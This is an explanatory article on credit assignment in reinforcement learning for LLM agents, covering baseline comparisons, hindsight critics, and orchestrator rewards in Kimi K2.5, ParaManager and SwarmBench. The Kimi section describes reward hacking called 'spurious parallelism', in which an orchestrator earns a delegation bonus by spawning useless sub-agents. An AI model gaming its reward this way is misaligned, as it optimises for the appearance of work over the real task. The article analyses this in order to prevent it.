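GiGPO, HiPER and VETTA all have published ALFWorld results with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the same baseline can score very differently from one paper to another:

| Baseline and model size | Feng and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 68.2% |
| GRPO, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 71.1% |
| PPO, 7 billion | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| GRPO, 7 billion | 77.6% | 85.4% |

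Peng and colleagues took their GiGPO result from the original paper, and HiPER beat it by 6.6 points. This lead is smaller than the 7.8-point gap between the two GRPO results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Two baselines called PPO can assign credit differently. According to Chen and colleagues, the PPO baseline in the GiGPO paper copies the final reward to each reply and calculates credit within that reply alone. Their own PPO baseline passes credit from one turn to the next.

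TRACE and Self-Credit both report results on BrowseComp-Plus, but they used different training data. TRACE trained on synthetic questions, while Self-Credit trained on 747 of the benchmark's own questions and tested on the other 83. Comparisons within each paper are therefore more informative than comparisons between the two papers.

### What reruns and logs can establish

None of these methods measures credit by rerunning the task from the same state with different actions. Zhang proves that the average difference in final reward between two such sets of runs is an unbiased estimate of an action's effect.

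Both sets of runs must restore the same state, including anything hidden from the agent, and use the same later policy, time limit and scoring rule, because the answer depends on those conditions. Suppose the agent in the cup task must choose between the sink and the cabinet. Going to the cabinet first adds only a few turns if the later policy always detects a dirty cup and washes it, but makes the attempt fail if the policy never detects it.

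Text logs can't always replace these reruns, as the earlier example of an agent with two tools showed. The same problem can arise in the kitchen. Suppose it has two taps and a valve whose setting the log doesn't record. The agent always uses the left tap when the valve is on and the right tap when it is off. Each setting occurs half the time, and every attempt succeeds. Two different worlds could produce this log:

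| | Valve on | Valve off | Average effect of using the left tap instead of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Only the left tap works | Both taps work | +½ |
| World 2 | Both taps work | Only the right tap works | −½ |

The agent never tries the tap that would fail, so the logs are identical.

Recording the valve setting wouldn't be enough, because the log would still contain only one tap for each setting. To learn the effect from logs, a researcher needs examples of both actions in the same situation. The log must also record anything that influences both the agent's choice and the result.

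GiGPO compares different actions that its attempts take from the same state, but the states have to match in every way that matters. The version that Yin and colleagues used as a baseline treats two states as the same if the agent's observations are identical. A cabinet might look the same whether the cup in the agent's hand is clean or dirty, so GiGPO could end up comparing actions taken in different situations.

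The tap example also requires a hidden setting that influences the agent's choice. If the log contains everything the model read and its choice is otherwise random, a researcher can still compare many attempts that share the same text. The risk is greater when the log leaves out images or parts of the context, or when a person made some of the choices.

### Critics that judge turns in hindsight

Several methods ask a language model to review a finished attempt and judge each turn. Zhang describes four:

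- HCAPO shows a critic the whole attempt, including the result, and has it imagine other ways each turn could have continued.
- C3 replaces a turn with a default action, and a language model estimates what would have happened next.
- CCPO treats each turn as a treatment in a causal model, much like a drug in a medical trial.
- CriticSearch gives a frozen model the full search and the correct answer, then turns its judgements into rewards.

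To measure the effect of using the left tap, such a critic has to estimate what the right tap would have done. The logs are identical in both worlds, so the critic's estimates will be the same on average. An estimated effect of +½ would be correct in World 1 but have the wrong sign in World 2. Knowing the final result or the correct answer doesn't help, because these are also the same in both worlds.

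Hindsight critics can still be useful. A language model knows that a dirty cup needs washing, so it can probably recognise the mistake in the cup task. However, its estimate depends on its understanding of the environment and, with C3, on the choice of default action. CCPO's formal guarantee holds only if its causal model is correct and no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the result. Zhang therefore recommends checking these critics against reruns from restored states. The same caution applies to the learned critics in ArCHer, HiPER and VETTA, and to TRACE's answer probabilities, because these are predictions rather than direct measurements of an action's effect.

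Zhang's survey also lists the difficulties that each of 42 methods for language models explicitly tries to address. Thirty-two deal with the lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps, and 19 with the difficulty of repeating an attempt exactly. Only ten deal with information hidden from the agent, which was the source of the problem in the tap example.

Two researchers classified the methods independently and agreed on 223 of 252 judgements (88.5%). The 42 papers were not a random sample. A positive classification means that a method addresses a difficulty, not that it solves it.

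## Kimi K2.5: rewarding an orchestrator that directs sub-agents

The agent in the cup task did all the work itself, but some language models now give parts of a task to other model instances, which adds another level to credit assignment. Suppose a user asks for a table with the founding date, architect and visitor numbers of 30 museums. An orchestrator can divide the museums among several sub-agents, have them search at the same time and combine their answers. If the table contains errors, a sub-agent may have misread a page, or the orchestrator may have given unclear instructions or made mistakes when combining correct results.

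The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to delegate in this way and described the method in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of training methods for teams of agents, Zhang (2026) considers the model the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but their public documentation doesn't disclose whether the companies used reinforcement learning to train the coordination.

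### A trained orchestrator with frozen sub-agents

The orchestrator can search the web, open pages and run code. It also has two tools for delegation: one creates a sub-agent with a name and a description of its role, and the other assigns it a task. Each sub-agent works in its own context and returns a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator decides whether and when to create sub-agents, and how many.

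Training updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed, intermediate versions of the model, and their messages count as part of the environment, like the text of a web page. The orchestrator's advantages are calculated as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation. To save compute, the team started with small sub-agents and switched to larger ones later.

The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. The first is credit assignment. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which sub-agents did their jobs. If the sub-agents also learned from the shared result, one that found ten correct dates could receive a penalty because another got a date wrong. The second reason is stability. HIRO's manager had to learn while its worker kept changing, and frozen sub-agents avoid this problem except when the team switches to larger ones. However, frozen sub-agents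 can't learn to work better with this orchestrator.

### Two temporary rewards

The orchestrator's reward is

r = r_perf + λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish.

The first term, r_perf, scores the final result. The second rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator defaults to doing everything itself. Early in training, poor delegation may well give worse results than working alone, so rewarding only results could discourage delegation before the model becomes good at it.

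The third term rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents finish. It addresses a form of reward hacking that the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator earns the second reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully.

Both weights fall to zero during training. To see why, consider an invented example in which r_perf is 1 for a correct answer, r_parallel is 1 for any attempt that uses sub-agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ are equal.

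| Attempt | Both weights 0.6 | Both weights 0.2 | Both weights 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, correct answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Delegates useful subtasks, all finished, correct answer | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Delegates pointless subtasks, all finished, wrong answer | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Delegates subtasks that are too large, none finished, wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

With weights of 0.6, pointless delegation with a wrong answer earns a higher reward than a correct answer without delegation. With weights of 0.2, correct answers earn the most, and the orchestrator still has an incentive to delegate. Once the weights reach zero, the reward depends only on the result.

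The third row also shows a limit of r_finish. A subtask can be easy to finish and still contribute nothing, so rewarding completion discourages impossible assignments more reliably than useless ones. Unlike potential-based shaping, these bonuses can change which policy is best, so the designers have to remove them to be sure that the last part of training optimises the task itself. FTW also started with a large reward for picking up a flag and lowered it later, but its outer loop found that change.

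The training tasks also encouraged delegation. The Kimi Team wrote synthetic prompts that require searching many independent sources or following several lines of reasoning, and added tasks such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel, but one agent working step by step would struggle to finish the tasks within its limits.

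### Critical steps

A limit on the total number of steps would give the orchestrator no credit for running sub-agents at the same time. The Kimi Team therefore limits what it calls critical steps, named after the critical path in a computation, the longest chain of operations that have to wait for one another. An attempt consists of T stages. In each stage t, the main agent acts, usually for one step, and may launch a group of sub-agents. The number of critical steps is

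Σ (S_main,t + max over i of S_sub,i,t), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where S_main,t is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by sub-agent i. Only the slowest sub-agent in each group counts.

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to launch three sub-agents, which take 5, 5 and 20 steps. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the work.

| Sub-agents | Critical steps | Total steps |
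|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 and 20 steps | 1 + 20 = 21 | 31 |
| The same, plus ten trivial sub-agents of 1 step each | 1 + 20 = 21 | 41 |
| The same ten, but launched in a second stage | 21 + 1 + 1 = 23 | 42 |
| The 20-step task divided into two of 10 steps | 1 + 10 = 11 | 31 |

The ten trivial sub-agents don't shorten the longest task, so they can't reduce the number of critical steps. Splitting that task in half nearly halves the number. The orchestrator therefore benefits from finding the slowest part of the work and dividing it evenly, as long as the parts don't depend on each other.

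However, the limit doesn't penalise waste. In the second row, the extra sub-agents add ten steps of computing but use none of the budget, because they finish while the 20-step task is still running. The measure also counts every step equally, although a slow web page can take far longer than a short calculation.

### Accuracy and time

The Kimi Team compared the full system, called Agent Swarm, with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. BrowseComp has difficult questions that require long web searches. WideSearch tasks require finding many facts at once and are scored by item-level F1, which is lower when entries are wrong or missing. The third benchmark, developed in-house, has large tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

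| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| In-house benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp is partly due to a weak comparison. The single agent had a context of 256,000 tokens, and any attempt that needed more counted as a failure. When the agent could instead discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which reduces the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. Sub-agents avoid this limit because each has its own context and sends back only its result. This is a real advantage of the design, as the Kimi Team says, but an orchestrator could have it without special training.

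The swarm could also do more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each sub-agent could take up to 100. The in-house tasks were designed to favour parallel work. The BrowseComp scores come from single runs, while the WideSearch scores are averages over four runs.

On WideSearch, the swarm reached a target score of 30% three times as fast as the single agent, and a target of 70% about 4.5 times as fast. Over that range, the single agent's running time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. The results cover waiting time, but not the total number of tokens or the cost of running all the sub-agents.

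*Kimi K2.5* doesn't give the values of λ₁ and λ₂ or the schedule for reducing them, and it describes r_parallel and r_finish only in words. It reports no experiment that removes either term, and no comparison with an orchestrator that had the same delegation tools but wasn't trained to use them. The published results therefore don't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of extra contexts and extra work. Accuracy and parallelism rose together during training, but r_parallel could have increased delegation while the model improved for other reasons.

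Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. For its successor, K2.6, Zhang cites company figures of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, which nobody has verified independently. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in July. The company later released the model's weights, a technical report and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). This section describes K2.5's reward, and later models may use a different one.

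### The value of creating one more sub-agent

Freezing the sub-agents removes the need to divide credit among them, but training still has to assign credit to the orchestrator's decisions. Suppose the museum sub-agents have returned their results, and the orchestrator can create another sub-agent to check them. The results conflict in half of all attempts. When they agree, the orchestrator never creates a checker, and 90% of attempts succeed. When they conflict, creating a checker raises the success rate from 20% to 50%.

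If the orchestrator always creates a checker after a conflict, the recorded success rate is 50% with a checker and 90% without one, so the checker appears to lower success by 40 percentage points. Separating the attempts by whether the results conflicted doesn't help, because the records include no conflicts handled without a checker. Zhang informally makes the more general point that a shared reward is not enough to identify the value of a decision to create a sub-agent.

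Training works better if the orchestrator sometimes creates a checker. Suppose it does so after half of the conflicts, which makes the overall success rate 62.5%. Without normalisation, creating a checker has an average advantage of 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125, and going without one after a conflict has an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.625 = −0.425. Both are negative because attempts with conflicts succeed less often than average, but the advantage of creating a checker is less negative, so training will favour it over many attempts.

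This gives r_parallel a second use. An orchestrator that hardly ever delegates produces almost no evidence about whether delegation would help. A bonus for creating sub-agents adds examples of delegation, much as HIRO's subgoals gave its learner varied experience.

Reruns from the same state could measure the effect directly, but they take a lot of compute with so many agents. If four sub-agents each need 60 more steps to finish the task, running eight continuations with the checker and eight without would take 3,840 sub-agent steps to evaluate one decision.

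### Methods that also credit the sub-agents

Other researchers train the whole team or assign credit to individual messages. M-GRPO extends GRPO to a hierarchy by calculating advantages separately for the main agent and its sub-agents, comparing attempts within each level.

Dr. MAS, which Zhang describes as a stability analysis of multi-agent GRPO, normalises rewards separately for each agent. Suppose a team makes eight attempts at a task and five succeed. A searcher takes part in all eight. A checker takes part in only four, mostly when something has gone wrong, and one of those succeeds. That makes 12 records, six of them from successful attempts. If all 12 share one mean and standard deviation, both are 0.5, and the advantages are as follows:

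| Agent and normalisation | Success | Failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, shared | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.25 |
| Checker, shared | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Searcher, separate | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0 |
| Checker, separate | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

With shared normalisation, most of the checker's updates are penalties, simply because it works on the harder attempts. Separate normalisation compares the checker's attempts only with each other. In principle, subtracting a different constant doesn't change the average direction of a policy-gradient update, so the main benefit should be less noise.

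Normalisation can't correct a misleading final reward, though. If the checker rightly rejects a wrong date but the attempt fails because of a missing architect, the checker still receives a penalty. C3 addresses this with counterfactual credit, which compares each message with a replacement. If the team would succeed 70% of the time after the checker's message and 40% of the time after a replacement, the message earns 0.3, whatever happened in this attempt.

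Zhang classifies M-GRPO as a direct study of orchestration, but Dr. MAS and C3 as only indirect evidence on it. Better credit for a message doesn't show whether the orchestrator should have created the agent that wrote it. Testing that would require a comparison with a run in which the sub-agent is removed and the rest of the task proceeds without it. Methods that train the sub-agents also bring back the instability that Moonshot avoided by freezing them.

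Little research has examined credit for individual turns or messages. Among the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 23 give signals to whole agents, 10 to roles, 8 to the orchestrator, 5 to turns and 2 to messages. C3 is the only one that explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for messages. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains the decision of when to stop. The collection is curated and runs up to May 2026, so these counts may not represent the whole field.

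### ParaManager: a reward that charges for every call

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete formula for a similar reward. Its orchestrator, ParaManager, has 4 billion parameters and directs models of 20 to 30 billion. ParaManager calls both agents and ordinary tools as functions that take an input and return a result with a status such as "OK" or "timeout". It can make up to four calls at once and has at most 12 rounds. As with K2.5, the orchestrator is trained only on its own tokens.

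ParaManager first learned from 4,470 successful examples, including some in which it recovered from a failed call. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then used 3,742 mathematics problems. The reward is a sum of four terms, each between 0 and 1:

R = R_task + R_fmt + R_div + R_eff.

- R_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
- R_fmt is the share of rounds in which the output has the required format.
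- R_div adds 0.5 if the average number of calls per round reaches a threshold and 0.5 if the number of different tools does.
- R_eff is the average of a score for length and a score for tool cost. Each score is 1 up to a target and falls steadily to 0 at twice the target.

The threshold in R_div caps the bonus for parallel calls, so an orchestrator that has reached it gains nothing from adding more. R_eff penalizes waste that critical steps do not count. If the target cost is 10 units and an attempt costs 15, the cost score is 0.5. Ten trivial sub-agents would add to the attempt's cost even if they ran alongside a longer task.

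But the four terms have equal weight, and the formula doesn't reduce the auxiliary ones during training. Suppose two attempts both have perfect format and efficiency. One gives the right answer but calls a single tool, one call at a time, so its reward is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. The other gives a wrong answer but makes enough parallel calls to enough tools, so its reward is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. GRPO would give both the same advantage.

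This should matter less as training proceeds. Once all the attempts in a group meet the format, diversity and efficiency targets, those three terms are equal across the group and cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean, leaving only the difference in answers. The tie can return whenever some attempts miss a target, whereas K2.5's auxiliary rewards disappear permanently when their weights reach zero.

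ParaManager also complicates credit assignment because the orchestrator decides when to stop, but a separate frozen model writes the final answer from the record of the attempt. The orchestrator can therefore collect good results and earn no task reward because the other model summarized them incorrectly. Yuan and colleagues report that ParaManager nevertheless outperformed fixed workflows and other orchestration methods, and that it worked with larger agents it had not used in training.

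### Whether more parallel work saves more time

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems from eight kinds of task, including downloading files, finding the cause of a software failure and writing long surveys. All the orchestrators could choose their sub-agents from the same set of models. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer the question themselves, so they had to delegate.

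The researchers measured parallel work in two ways. The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at the same time. The parallelism gain is the time the subtasks would have taken one after another, divided by the time they actually took. If three ten-minute subtasks run together and finish in ten minutes, the gain is 3.

Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, consistent with its training, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly lower rate than Kimi K2.5 and at least as large a gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well an orchestrator arranges the work, in particular whether it avoids unnecessary waiting and repeated subtasks.

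Parallelism gain can overstate the benefit. If two of the three ten-minute subtasks are identical, the gain is still 3, although a single agent could have done the useful work in 20 minutes. The compared models also differ in many other ways, so a stronger test would vary the number of sub-agents that one orchestrator may use.

K2.5's average accuracy was 32.8, ninth of the ten orchestrators, while GPT-5.4 led with 50.5. K2.5 came second to GPT-5.4 on two tasks that depend on delegation, root cause analysis and a treasure hunt, but on wide search it scored 12.1 to GPT-5.4's 38.7. K2.5 was working with unfamiliar sub-agents and had no tools of its own, so these results don't contradict Moonshot's. They do suggest that its skill at directing copies of itself transfers only partly to other sub-agents.

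Gao and colleagues also used a language model to grade how well the orchestrators divided tasks, delegated them and combined the results. Scores were consistently lowest for combining results. Neither of K2.5's auxiliary rewards covers this step, since one depends on creating sub-agents and the other on whether they finish. If an orchestrator loses a correct date while assembling the museum table, only r_perf can reflect the mistake, and it applies equally to everything else the orchestrator did.
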